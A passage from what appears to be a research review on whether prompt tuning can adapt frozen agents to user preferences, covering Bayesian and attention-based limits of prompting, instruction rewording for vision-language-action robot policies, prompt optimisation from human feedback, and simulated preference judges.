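The guarantee fails when the target is a mixture of tasks. Suppose each new sequence comes from a coin with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. The ideal predictor starts undecided, moves quickly towards one of the two coins, and stops there. The table compares it with a predictor that has a uniform prior, first without a prompt and then with a balanced prompt of ten heads and ten tails:

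| Flips after the prompt | Ideal for the two coins | Uniform prior, no prompt | Uniform prior, balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 2 heads | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 5 heads | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

The balanced prompt makes matters worse because it is strong evidence for a fair coin, which is not one of the two options. Even four heads and four tails make a fair coin about six times as plausible as one that lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8.

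No other sequence of flips can produce two peaks either. With a uniform prior, the plausibility of a bias $\theta$ after $h$ heads and $t$ tails is proportional to $\theta^h(1-\theta)^t$, which has a single peak at $h/(h+t)$. More flips can move this peak and make it narrower.

*Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026), a study by an overlapping team, searched for the best prompts for mixtures like this one. For coins with a 0.2 and 0.8 probability of heads, using no prompt worked best. For coins with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the best prompt was 11 heads and 11 tails, because a single peak around 0.5 covers both fairly well.

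One exception is when every pretraining coin has a bias of either one third or two thirds, because a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would not favor either bias. Genewein and colleagues also construct artificial predictors that treat a prompt as a program, so they can adopt any mixture. They consider these predictors far removed from how developers train large models today.

### A task that pretraining left out

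Prompts can also fail on tasks that require substantially new behaviour. If a task has a prior probability of zero, Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood of the evidence by zero, and no prompt can make the task plausible.

When given a task that wasn't in pretraining, the predictor can become confident in the nearest task that was, and more examples of the new task can make it more confident. Suppose pretraining used only coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.7, and we want predictions for a coin with probability 0.6. Ten flips with six heads are a representative sample of the new coin, but they favour 0.7 over 0.2 by about 36 to 1, so the predictor's estimate rises to 0.69. Longer representative samples bring it still closer to 0.7.

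It is hard to say in general what counts as substantially new. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this problem for large language models, whose pretraining data nobody can describe as a simple set of tasks.

### Soft prompts on real networks

These arguments apply to an ideal predictor that reads real coin flips. A soft prompt can contain inputs that no sequence of flips would produce, so the arguments don't strictly cover it. Genewein and colleagues therefore trained a small transformer and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time) and compared several ways of adapting them.

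They first tuned both networks to a single coin with a bias of 0.2. They tried all 64 possible prompts of six real flips. None reached the best possible performance, because the formula gives 0.25 for one head in six flips and 0.125 for no heads, and neither matches 0.2. A soft prompt of the same length did reach it. It was made of six vectors of 128 numbers each, fed in after the layer that normally encodes the flips. Its advantage lasted well beyond the 50 flips used for tuning, with only slight losses up to 200.

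On the equal mixture of 0.2 and 0.8, soft prompts improved the predictions but fell short of the ideal, even when the prompt was lengthened from six vectors to 25. Updating all the weights reached the ideal, as did low-rank updates to the transformer. This is good evidence that the frozen network is the obstacle, since the same data was enough once the weights could change. It also suggests that the Bayesian limits remain useful for soft prompts, although a failure on one mixture can't show that they always hold for soft prompts.

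The result that fits the account least well came from networks with no pretraining. A soft prompt made an untrained transformer predict the two-coin mixture almost as well as possible, though the same method had little effect on an untrained LSTM. The prompt can't have selected a task the transformer had already learned, because it hadn't learned any. But the transformer's predictions deteriorated rapidly after 50 flips, the length used for tuning, whereas the pretrained transformer prompted for a single coin continued to predict well.

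This suggests a practical way to distinguish eliciting a behaviour from teaching it. A prompt elicits a behaviour when it only has to identify one that the weights already contain, and teaches when it has to supply the behaviour itself. An elicited behaviour should carry over to situations missing from the tuning data, because pretraining covered them. There is no such reason to expect a behaviour that exists only in the prompt to carry over.

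### Why an expert can be a poor example

Even if the right behaviour is already in the weights, an expert demonstration may not be the best prompt for eliciting it, because the strongest evidence for a task can differ from a typical example of it. If the pretraining tasks are two coins that land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.7, the prompt that identifies the 0.7 coin most quickly is an unbroken run of heads. Five heads favour that coin by about 525 to 1, while four heads and a tail, a more typical result for it, favour it by only about 56 to 1.

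Wenliang and colleagues found the same effect in a decision-making problem where an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, left and right, with unknown chances of paying out. They simulated players ranging from the least skilled, who choose at random, to the most skilled, who use Thompson sampling. Here, that means drawing a plausible payout rate for each machine and choosing the machine with the higher rate.

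In each pretraining example, a player made eight choices on one pair of machines and then 300 on a new pair. Play on the first pair served as the prompt. Since only the player stayed the same, the prompt revealed only how skilled the player was. The aim was to find the prompt that would make the trained predictor play best on the new machines.

A prompt consists of eight choices and eight results, which allows $2^{16}=65{,}536$ possibilities, few enough to try them all. In the best prompts, the player tries one machine, wins nothing, switches to the other, and wins every time. The last result makes no difference, because no choice follows it. These prompts led to higher returns than demonstrations by the expert player, as did a hand-written prompt that showed no exploration. Demonstrations had to be about 60 items long, roughly four times the length of the best prompt, to match it.

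The prompt has to show skill, and an expert's choices don't always do so. After one loss on the left machine and a win on the right, an expert chooses the right machine again with probability 5/6, and each further win raises this probability. Over all eight choices, the expert is about 53 times as likely as a random player to produce the winning pattern. If both machines pay about equally well, the player might instead win once and lose once on the left, do the same on the right, and then repeat the cycle. The expert is only about three times as likely as a random player to make these choices, so this demonstration gives little evidence of skill, even though it may be as expert as the first.

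A run of wins on one machine identifies an expert only because the other players in the pretraining data were less skilled players of a particular kind. Someone who didn't know this would have little reason to choose such a prompt. The researchers saw something similar when they trained GPT-2 further on film reviews. "Already forgetting about it." was among the best prompts they tried for predicting both negative and positive reviews.

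The best-looking demonstration may therefore not be the best trajectory prompt. A clip of a cheetah accelerating smoothly could fit several target speeds, while a less graceful clip might fit only one.

### What attention allows

The Bayesian account starts from the pretraining data. Another set of results starts from the transformer's architecture, in particular from attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of the input. For each position, the network computes a weighted average over the items it can read, with weights that add up to one. Some of the weight goes to the prompt and the rest to the content, here the agent's own recent history. For input $i$, the result is

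$$\text{output}_i=(1-\alpha_i)\,c_i+\alpha_i\,v.$$

Here $c_i$ is the average over the content alone, $v$ is the average over the prompt, and $\alpha_i$ is the prompt's share of the attention. Changing the prompt changes $v$ and $\alpha_i$, but within one attention layer it does not change $c_i$. If one item gets 60% of the attention and another gets 40%, adding a prompt that takes half the attention reduces these to 30% and 20%, which keeps their ratio at three to two.

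*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) concludes from this property that prompts and similar methods are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning. They can elicit skills that the pretrained network already has, but may not be able to teach it a task that requires new attention patterns. For example, an agent may have learned to ignore the velocity of one foot and now need to attend to it. A prompt can shift an attention layer's output, but it cannot raise the weight of the foot's velocity relative to the other readings.

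Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) used the same structure in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* to construct data that no prompt can fit. Their example needs only two input sequences, which end with the same item. At that item, the prompt contributes the same vector, $v$, in both sequences, because $v$ depends only on the prompt and the item. The correct outputs require $v$ to lie in one range of directions for the first sequence and another for the second, and the researchers chose the sequences so that these ranges don't overlap.

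A longer prompt does not always help. In one study's experiment with a single-layer transformer, the error stopped falling once the prompt passed a certain length, while ordinary fine-tuning and low-rank updates brought it almost to zero. The study also shows that some datasets with $n$ examples need a prompt of at least $n$ items, so a short prompt can fail where a longer one would work.

These are worst cases that the researchers built for a given network. The proof of the two-sequence example covers one layer, and Wang and colleagues list deeper networks as an open problem. In a deeper network, the shift a prompt causes in one layer changes the next layer's input, so later attention patterns can change too. Wang and colleagues do prove a limit on what prompts can fit in networks with several layers, but only under restrictions on the weights and the size of the prompt.

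*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the importance of the attention argument. In its experiments, prefix-tuning, which inserts adjustable vectors inside the network's attention layers, can change a language model's attention patterns considerably and still perform badly. The paper attributes this to the balance between prefix and input. When the prefix is short and the input is long, $\alpha_i$ is small and the prefix has little influence. A longer prefix has more influence but leaves less weight for the input. As a rough illustration, if Prompt-DT spread its attention evenly, a five-step prompt would receive a fifth of it and a forty-step prompt two-thirds.

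This is consistent with the algebra, which concerns the ratios within one layer. But it makes the algebra a weaker guide to practice, since prompts may fail for other reasons long before they reach the theoretical limit.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove related results for prompts made of real words. A prompt much shorter than the task is unlikely to help a network that could not already solve the task. With a prompt much longer than the task, the network is likely to give the same answer to all questions that share a length and a final word. The equivalent for a robot would be to ignore its current state when acting. Yu and colleagues also show that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. These results don't transfer directly to trajectory prompts, whose items are continuous,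 but they show that a good prompt can exist and still be hard to find.

### Proofs that prompts can do anything

Other theorems seem to contradict these negative results, including one by Wang and colleagues themselves. They prove that a suitably built transformer can approximate any function whose output doesn't change too abruptly, given the right prompt. This is consistent with their negative results because of how they build the transformer. They round inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions, and build a network that contains all of them. The prompt only selects a function by its index, so this is an extreme case of elicitation. With one input and one output, each rounded to ten levels, there are $10^{10}$ functions, and a prompt of ten numbers is enough to index them.

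Later results assume much less about the network. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov et al., 2024) proves that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function when given a suitable prefix. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves a similar result for a single attention layer with random, untrained weights.

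In Hsu and Lai's construction, the prompt makes the network imitate a classical statistical method that stores example points with their outputs and answers a new query by averaging the outputs of nearby points. The prompt therefore works as a table of the desired function, and greater accuracy requires a longer prompt, larger numbers in the prompt, or a wider network.

For control, the table would have to cover the states a robot encounters. Even if the states of a running cheetah varied in only three independent ways, ten levels of each would make 1,000 points, and someone would have to know the right action at every one. A five-step trajectory prompt has only 15 items. A prompt can in principle teach almost anything, but the short prompts in the robot experiments are long enough only to identify a behaviour, and far too short to specify it in full.

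### Three kinds of preference

Applying these theorems and coin experiments to preferences is an inference, because none of them involves a robot or a person's taste. The conclusions differ between users.

The easiest case is when pretraining covered the behaviour the user wants. Suppose she wants the cheetah to run at 2 metres per second, and the agent trained on many speeds between 0 and 3. Her preference is a single covered task, so a good prompt should exist, and her feedback is needed only to find it. The users who adapted Ng and colleagues' walking robot were probably in this position, so their comparisons were used to identify the gait each of them wanted, not to train the planner to produce a new one.

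Prompt tuning may fail when users prefer behaviour that pretraining never covered. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to run on one leg by changing its weights. If a frozen agent's pretraining recordings contain nothing like this, the Bayesian account predicts that a short prompt will produce the nearest familiar movement, perhaps a limp. The feedback might not reveal the problem, because a user who ranks 15 candidates always has a favourite, even if all of them run on two legs. The search will then appear to progress as the limp becomes more pronounced. The same limit may explain the two Minecraft tasks at which STEVE-1 never succeeded. But Preference Goal Tuning had no successful attempts to learn from, so it might have failed there even if a suitable vector existed.

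A third problem arises when one prompt has to serve two users who disagree. If one wants a speed of 1 and the other wants 3, separate prompts should serve them well, because each preference is a single covered task. With a shared prompt, the two users rank runs at speeds between 1 and 3 in exactly opposite order, so their estimates in ZO-RankSGD cancel and the prompt doesn't change. Pooling their demonstrations may be worse, since an agent trained on all speeds could treat them as evidence for a speed of about 2, which neither user wants.

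Ideally, the shared prompt would leave the agent undecided until later evidence showed whom it was serving. This is the two-coin problem again, and the account predicts that a prompt can't solve it if pretraining covered the whole range of speeds. A prompt might work if the agent had trained only on speeds of 1 and 3. Even then, a Decision Transformer that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of the possible actions when it is uncertain, so an agent undecided between running forward and backward might go nowhere. Diffusion planners can generate one of several distinct movements, so they may handle such uncertainty better.

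### From coins to cheetahs

Genewein and colleagues say that the theory extends straightforwardly beyond predicting sequences, and they cite earlier work on decision-making in which trained agents came close to the Bayesian ideal. The slot-machine study also supports this, but both it and the earlier work use small problems with a known distribution of tasks. Prompt-DT was trained on only 35 target speeds in Cheetah-vel, and it is not guaranteed to interpolate between them as an ideal predictor would. A control agent's actions also affect what it observes next, so small errors can lead it into states missing from the recorded data.

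These predictions can be tested in existing simulators. One could pretrain a cheetah agent on speeds from 0 to 2, then adapt it to a speed of 3 with either a soft prompt or low-rank updates, both trained on the same data. If the account carries over, the agent with low-rank updates should reach 3, while the one with the soft prompt should stall near 2. A held-out speed of 1.5 would serve as a control, since both should reach it.

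To test conflicting user preferences, researchers could start each episode with a short signal that shows whether the target speed is 1 or 3. They would pretrain one agent on all speeds and another on just those two, then search for a single prompt for each agent that lets it respond correctly to the signal. The account predicts that the search would fail for the first agent and succeed for the second, and that updating the weights would work for both.

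The most relevant test for human preferences would be to repeat Ng and colleagues' study after deleting every recording that resembles the gentle hopping one user wanted. The researchers would pretrain the agent again and try to satisfy the same preference. If a short tuned vector still produced the hop, even from starting positions absent from the tuning data, prompts would be doing more than selecting among learned behaviours. If only weight updates restored the hop, a user with an unusual taste would need a retrained agent, no matter how many comparisons they made.

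## Does the approach carry over to agents instructed in language?

Many newer robot policies take their instructions as text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images and a sentence such as "put carrot on plate", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Its developers start from a model that already handles images and text, and train it further on robot recordings with written descriptions. The written instruction replaces the trajectory prompt, so prompt tuning becomes a search for a better sentence.

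ZO-RankSGD can't run this search without modification, because it relies on adding small amounts of noise to each candidate, and sentences are discrete strings of words. Changing one letter may have a larger effect than rewriting the whole sentence. An advantage of searching over sentences is that a person can read every candidate.

### How much the wording matters

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, compared instructions that ask for the same thing and differ by one edit. They ran two VLAs, π0 and π0.5, at least 50 times per instruction in simulation:

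| VLA | Edit | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "switch on the stove" becomes "switch on the hot plate" | 100% to 2% |
| π0.5 | "plate" becomes "dish" | −56 points |
| π0 | "plate" becomes "dish" | −19 points |
| π0 | "soda" becomes "pepsi" | +39 points |
| π0 | "Pepsi" becomes "pepsi" | +44 points |
| π0 | "purple eggplant" loses the word "purple" | 69% to 8% |

On another eggplant task, adding "purple" lowered π0's success by 30 points, even though this copy of π0 had already been trained on several phrasings of each task, a standard remedy for such gaps. Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, since the researchers tested 426 pairs on π0.5 without correcting for the number of tests, but chance cannot explain a drop from 100% to 2%.

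Other VLAs have the same weakness. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026), the success rate of OpenVLA, an older VLA, fell from 81% to 49% when the object was heavier and the instruction described it in a new way. The extra weight accounted for at most 8 of the 32 points. *LIBERO-Para*, a benchmark of paraphrased instructions, reports losses of 23 to 52 points for seven VLA configurations.

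A VLA can also fail by hardly using the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that rewording the instruction barely affected OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, and raises the possibility that the model ignores the text. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a direct test: giving the robot the instruction for a different task. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task in 98.0% of runs with the right instruction and 96.4% with the wrong one. On another set, the wrong instruction reduced its success rate on the original task from 100% to zero.

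In the second set, all the tasks share one scene, so the image doesn't show which task to do. A network gains little by learning to use its prompt if the rest of the input already identifies the task. This can't be the whole explanation, because a third set of tasks also shares a scene, where the wrong instruction only lowered success from 96.8% to 74.4%.

Better wording can therefore recover a lot of performance. Watts and Cui had a model propose 16 phrasings in each of three rounds, ran them all, and kept the best. With the standard instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks whose instructions named objects missing from its training text. The best phrasings reduced this gap to 3 points, so much of it came from the wording rather than a lack of skill.

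They then had a language model condense the scored phrasings into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never writing "dish". Another model uses these rules to rewrite each new instruction once, before the robot moves. On twelve tasks not used to make the rules, the rewriting raised π0's success by 16% to 27% in relative terms, without changing its weights.

### Choosing a new instruction as the robot moves

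A task with several stages may need several instructions. Bhatia, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning*, asked a version of π0.5 to move a hammer to a plate and then grasp a mushroom. It moved the mushroom to the plate and picked up a spoon. Their method, SARL, keeps the VLA frozen and learns which instruction to give it at each point:

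1. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, looks at the scene and the goal and proposes up to nine short instructions (four in simulation).
2. A separate small network, the Q-function, estimates the reward still to come if the robot follows each instruction $\ell$ in the current situation $s$.
3. The program picks an instruction at random, with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,\ell)}$. If two instructions have values of 2 and 0, it picks the better one 88% of the time.
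4. The VLA follows the instruction, for one time step on the real robot and for 120 in simulation.
5. The program moves the estimate towards the reward received plus the average value of the next situation. Over many episodes, credit for a success spreads back to the instructions that led to it.

The program keeps the first 32 to 100 suggested instructions and numbers them. The Q-function identifies each instruction by its number rather than its text, and learns what tends to happen after it. Bhatia and colleagues chose numbering because ordinary numerical representations of text were a poor guide to how the VLA would respond.

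The feedback was task reward, and the tests covered four tasks on a real WidowX robot arm and ten in the Libero-10 simulation benchmark. The VLA almost never succeeded on most of them under the original instructions. SARL raised the success rate to as much as 80% within 60 to 100 episodes. Each rate on the real arm was measured over only ten runs, so an observed 80% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. In simulation, SARL improved the success rate on five tasks and maintained it on a sixth that was already nearly solved, but no method solved the other four.

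A vision-language model that chose instructions by itself, learning from past attempts, did better than the single original instruction but worse than SARL. Its instructions were sensible English, but the VLA followed them badly. When an instruction mentioned the hammer, the robot went for the spoon, and when the instruction was "drop the sushi in the bowl", the robot let go of the sushi too early. SARL learned to make the robot get the hammer by using directions such as "move right".

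Language accounted for only part of the improvement in simulation. Bhatia and colleagues also added a command that returns the arm to its starting position, using an ordinary controller instead of the VLA. They found this command necessary for progress on Libero-10, but the competing methods that adjust the robot's actions could not use it because they worked with one fixed instruction.

### Finding a prompt and then training without it

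*Prompt Driven Exploration* (Jiang, Marangola and colleagues, 2026) uses prompt search as the first stage of ordinary reinforcement learning. Its method, PDE, is for policies that almost never succeed. Such a policy earns no rewards to learn from, and small random changes to its movements mostly lead to the same failure.

In the first stage, the VLA's weights stay frozen. A vision-language model takes video of failed attempts and outputs a possible explanation for the failure and a rewritten instruction. Given the instruction "close the microwave", a weakly trained π0.5 picked up a mug, probably because a similar training task involved putting a mug in the microwave. Given "push on the microwave door until it shuts", it closed the door in some runs.

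In the second stage, an algorithm called PPO updates the weights to make successful actions more likely. The program mixes the discovered prompts with the original instruction and uses the original more often as the policy improves. It also combines the probability of each action under the original instruction $p_g$ with its probability under the discovered prompt $p$:

$$\sqrt{\pi(a\mid o,p_g)\;\pi(a\mid o,p)},$$

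where $a$ is the action and $o$ is what the robot observes. Suppose an action has a probability of 0.01 under the original instruction and 0.64 under the discovered prompt. The combined value is 0.08, and doubling either probability multiplies it by the same factor, so training pushes equally on both. With an ordinary average, nearly all the push would go to the discovered prompt, which the robot won't receive after training.

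The feedback is a 1 or 0 for task success and the vision-language model's diagnosis. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of altered tabletop tasks, PDE helped most where the starting policy rarely succeeded. On one task, its success rate rose from 4.3% at the start of the second stage to 77.7%, while PPO with random action noise stayed at zero. In three tasks on a real Franka arm, its average success rate after 128 training runs per task was more than twice that of PPO with action noise.

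Random paraphrases did no better than action noise, so the improvement came from studying the failures, not just from varying the wording. Jiang and colleagues say that PDE can only elicit movements already in the VLA's repertoire, as the Bayesian account of prompting would predict. In a test with a language model on programming problems, PDE learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learning at first but finished behind it.

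### Text prompts for language-model agents

Agents built on language models are easier to prompt, because their developers trained them to follow many kinds of written instructions. Outside users often can't access the model's weights, so the prompt may be all they can change.

Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, trained a small language model to write prompts for a larger frozen one. The small model is given earlier prompts with their scores and a written critique of their mistakes. On τ-bench, where an agent uses software tools to handle customers' requests, success rose from 74% to 91%. The reward was task accuracy, which requires someone to define the correct outcome in advance.

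A user without an answer key can still say which of two responses they prefer. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024) designed APOHF for this case in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*. A language model first writes a pool of candidate prompts from a few examples or the user's rough prompt. In each round, the program picks two prompts, shows the user the response to each, and records which response the user prefers.

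Lin and colleagues also use the Bradley-Terry model, with a hidden score for each prompt. A small network $h$ learns to predict these scores from the comparisons so far. It receives each prompt as a vector, so it can give similar scores to similar prompts.

The first prompt in each pair, $x_1$, is the one with the highest predicted score. The second is the one that maximises

$$h(x)+\nu\,\lVert\nabla h(x)-\nabla h(x_1)\rVert_{V^{-1}}.$$

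The gradient $\nabla h(x)$ describes how the prediction for $x$ would change if the network's weights changed. If two prompts have similar gradients, comparing them would teach the network little. The matrix $V$ records past comparisons, so the bonus shrinks for differences the user has already judged. The constant $\nu$ sets the weight given to uncertainty.

Suppose prompts A, B and C have predicted scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. A becomes the first prompt. B resembles A and gets a bonus of 0.05, while C is unfamiliar and gets 0.4. Their totals are 0.75 and 0.9, so the user compares A with C.

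In 30 text tasks, APOHF found better prompts than three alternatives given the same number of comparisons. In one task, naming the larger of two animals, the best prompt's accuracy rose from 30% to 55% after 60 comparisons and to 100% after 120.

A program, not a person, made all of these comparisons. It computed each prompt's accuracy on a test set, then picked the preferred prompt at random, with odds based on the difference in accuracy. If Lin and colleagues used the raw accuracies, as their description suggests, a prompt with 70% accuracy would beat one with 45% only 56% of the time, making the simulated user very noisy. Two other experiments simulated preferences from the similarity between images and from a learned reward model. The results show that the search can cope with random errors, but the experiments didn't test systematic ones, such as a preference for longer answers.

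Later work relies even less on human judges. According to *PrefPO* (2026), a 2025 successor called PDO replaced the human comparisons with comparisons made by a language model. PrefPO also uses a language model as its judge, and the judge writes feedback that guides the next prompt.

APOHF would also suit a VLA, with the user comparing pairs of video clips of the robot following instructions from a pool. But a robot's success varies from run to run, even with the same instruction. For example, two instructions for the purple eggplant succeed 69% and 8% of the time. If the user saw one clip of each, the runs would both succeed or both fail about a third of the time, leaving the user little basis for choosing between them.

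### A bound on how far prompting can fall short

Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, ask how much reward a user could lose by optimising prompts instead of fine-tuning the model. In their set-up, a small model called the prompter rewrites the user's prompt $x$ as $x'$, and a frozen model $\pi_F$ responds to $x'$. The fine-tuned model $\pi^*$ responds to $x$ directly. Training pushes the prompter $\rho$ towards higher reward, with a penalty $\lambda$ for moving away from its starting version $\rho_0$. For the best prompter under this rule, $\rho^*$, they prove that

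$$\text{gap}\;\le\;r_{\max}\,\mathbb E\big[d(\pi^*(x),\pi_F(x))\big]+r_{\max}\,\mathbb E\big[d(\pi_F(x),\pi_F(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[D(\rho^*\Vert\rho_0)\big].$$

The gap is the fine-tuned model's average reward minus the prompted model's. The distance $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of responses, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The starting prompter $\rho_0$ produces $x'$ in the middle term. The divergence $D$ measures how far training has moved the prompter.

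The proof goes from the fine-tuned model to the prompted one in three steps. Replacing the fine-tuned model with the frozen one lowers the reward by at most the first term. Letting the untrained prompter rewrite the prompts lowers it by at most the second. Training the prompter then raises it by at least $\lambda D$, the trained prompter's penalty, because the trained prompter has the highest reward after the penalty is subtracted and the untrained prompter's penalty is zero.

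Suppose a good response is worth 1 and a bad one 0. The fine-tuned model gives good responses 90% of the time. The frozen model does so 50% of the time with the original prompt and 80% with a better one. If $\lambda=0.1$ and the starting prompter already finds the better prompt half the time, the bound is 0.50, but the actual gap is only 0.11. The bound isn't useful here, because the gap would be only 0.40 even with no rewriting. If the starting prompter finds the better prompt 1% of the time, the bound is 0.37 and the actual gap is 0.35. The bound is much tighter, but prompting has also achieved less.

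The result assumes that rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, that one reward function represents what users want, and that training finds the exact optimum for both models. It also gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that prompting must do worse. Trivedi and colleagues leave lower limits to future work.

They also suggest that a limited change to the prompter can match fine-tuning, because a large enough $D$ would bring the bound down to zero. But by the same proof, $\lambda D$ cannot exceed the reward the prompter gains through training. If no rewrite improves the responses, $D$ stays at zero and the bound does not shrink.

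The bound would be weak for a robot because its "response" is a whole trajectory. If two policies act differently in 2% of steps, the distance $d$ between their trajectories can reach 0.91 after 120 steps. The bound's first term alone would then allow the prompted robot to lose nearly all the available reward.

Trivedi and colleagues scored responses with a learned reward model and asked GPT-4, a language model, to choose between responses generated with and without the prompter. On average across twelve combinations of models and datasets, GPT-4 preferred the responses generated with the prompter 58% of the time and those generated without it 29% of the time.

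### What the studies measured

| Method | What it searches for | Do the agent's weights change? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting rules | Wordings that suit the VLA | No | Task success |
| SARL | The next instruction | No, but a separate network learns | Task success |
| PDE | Instructions that produce first successes | Yes, in the second stage | Task success |
| Trained prompter (Sayana and colleagues) | Prompts for each kind of task | No, but the prompter's do | Task accuracy |
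| APOHF | The best prompt in a pool | No, but a separate network learns | Accuracy, image similarity and a learned reward |
| Align-Pro | A rewrite of each user prompt | No, but the prompter's do | A learned reward and GPT-4's choices |

None of these results comes from people choosing the behaviour they prefer. Asking them would be practical for SARL, since one person could watch all 60 to 100 episodes and mark each as good or bad in place of the task reward. If the person compared episodes instead, the program would first have to turn the comparisons into a reward function, because the Q-function learns from rewards.

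### Does a readable prompt help a person check the agent?

A user can read a language prompt and reject it before the robot moves, but would have to replay a recording to check a trajectory prompt. Reading the prompt can also reveal what the search has picked up by accident. APOHF's best prompt for the animal task began "choose the animal that is larger in size" but ended with a list of animals unrelated to the question. A reader would notice the list and could test the prompt without it. In PDE, one successful change was to ask for a container "completely" on a rack, which showed the researchers what the robot had been getting wrong.

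The objection is that the search rewards text for its effect on the agent, whatever the text means. Jiang and colleagues say that a prompt need not describe the task, and that ungrammatical or odd prompts are fine if they work. One of their successful prompts was "do not close the cabinet close microwave". SARL takes even less account of meaning, because its Q-function handles instructions only as numbers. A log of its choices would look like a sensible plan, but SARL might have chosen "move right" because of what the VLA happens to do when given that instruction, which could be different in another kitchen.

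OpenVLA-OFT has the opposite problem. On some tasks it does the same thing whatever instruction it is given, so approving the text would not amount to approving the behaviour. The wrong-instruction test is a simple way to detect this, because if the robot's behaviour stays the same when the instruction changes, the text isn't controlling it. Running several paraphrases would show whether the behaviour depends on the instruction's meaning or on a particular word.

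Sometimes the informative text isn't even kept. After PDE's second stage, the robot receives only "close the microwave", the same instruction it received when it was picking up the mug. The new behaviour is in the weights, where a user can't read it.

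## Does a higher score show that a preference has been met?

Most of the evidence so far consists of returns, success rates and imitation errors. These show whether a method improves what the researchers chose to measure. The more closely that measure matches people's preferences, the stronger the evidence that the method gives them what they want.

Ng and colleagues mention artificial limbs as one use for controllers that adapt to each user. Suppose a company tunes a powered knee in this way. Four different things could count as success:

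| What might count as success | For the knee | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The environment's reward | Simulated walking speed, minus the energy used | Read it from the simulator |
| The comparisons a person gives | Which of two short walks the wearer picks | Ask the wearer |
| What the person wants | To get through a working day without tiring | Ask again after weeks of use |
| What is good for those affected | Hips and a back that stay healthy | Follow the wearer medically for years |

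The wearer may reject the fastest stride because it feels unsteady. They may prefer a springy stride in every short comparison but find it exhausting by the afternoon. A stride they are happy with all day may slowly damage a hip. Hu and colleagues overlook these differences when they assume that preference amounts to maximising reward.

### Why researchers use the reward anyway

If a person takes 7 to 11 hours to rank the candidates for one run of Prompt-Tuning DT, four tasks with three random seeds each would take 84 to 132 hours, and testing a second method would double that. A script can rank them in almost no time, and anyone who repeats the experiment gets the same labels.

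With a scripted judge, the experimenter also knows the right answer, and Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) make this case for simulated judges in *B-Pref*. An agent that learned from real people is hard to score because nobody can look up the reward function in a person's head. When the labels come from a known reward, the experimenter can measure how much of it the trained agent earns.

This makes scripted labels a reasonable first test. A method that can't recover a known reward from error-free labels probably won't do better with an unknown preference and inconsistent labels. The test is less useful as a final check, because passing it only shows that the method can recover that known reward.

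### Simulated judges that make mistakes

Lee and colleagues thought that a perfect judge was unrealistic, so they built simulated ones with human weaknesses. Most are variations on the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{\beta R_A}}{e^{\beta R_A}+e^{\beta R_B}},\qquad R=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_t.$$

The judge always picks the clip with the higher total when $\beta$ is very large, and picks at random when $\beta=0$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the end of the clip counts more than the beginning, as it might for someone who mainly remembers what they saw last. At $\gamma=0.9$, the setting in *B-Pref*, the last ten steps of a 30-step clip carry 68% of the weight.

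The benchmark has six judges. One is perfect, one chooses with the probabilities above at $\beta=1$, and one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Of the other three, one skips pairs in which both clips are poor, one declares a tie when the totals are close, and one gives more weight to the end of each clip.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms that learn a reward function from comparisons, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did badly with the judges that could give wrong answers. Skipped pairs and ties did not worsen results, and on a four-legged robot they led to better results than perfect labels.

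Random mistakes may do less damage to a search over prompts, because the search averages many comparisons. By a rough calculation, getting one comparison in ten wrong shrinks the useful part of a ZO-RankSGD estimate by a fifth. About 56% more separate comparisons would make up for the loss.

All six judges use the same reward and differ only in how reliably they apply it. None of them can mark an agent down for limping if the reward ignores the limp. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can cope with careless judges, but not whether it can satisfy a judge who wants something other than what the reward measures.

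### Do people add up rewards?

Under the standard model, people judge a clip by its total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The second clip has the lower total because the scrape is penalized and the first clip doesn't include the crash. Most people would still prefer the second.

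Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip with total reward $R$ is

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big[R+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward an agent could still collect from state $s$.

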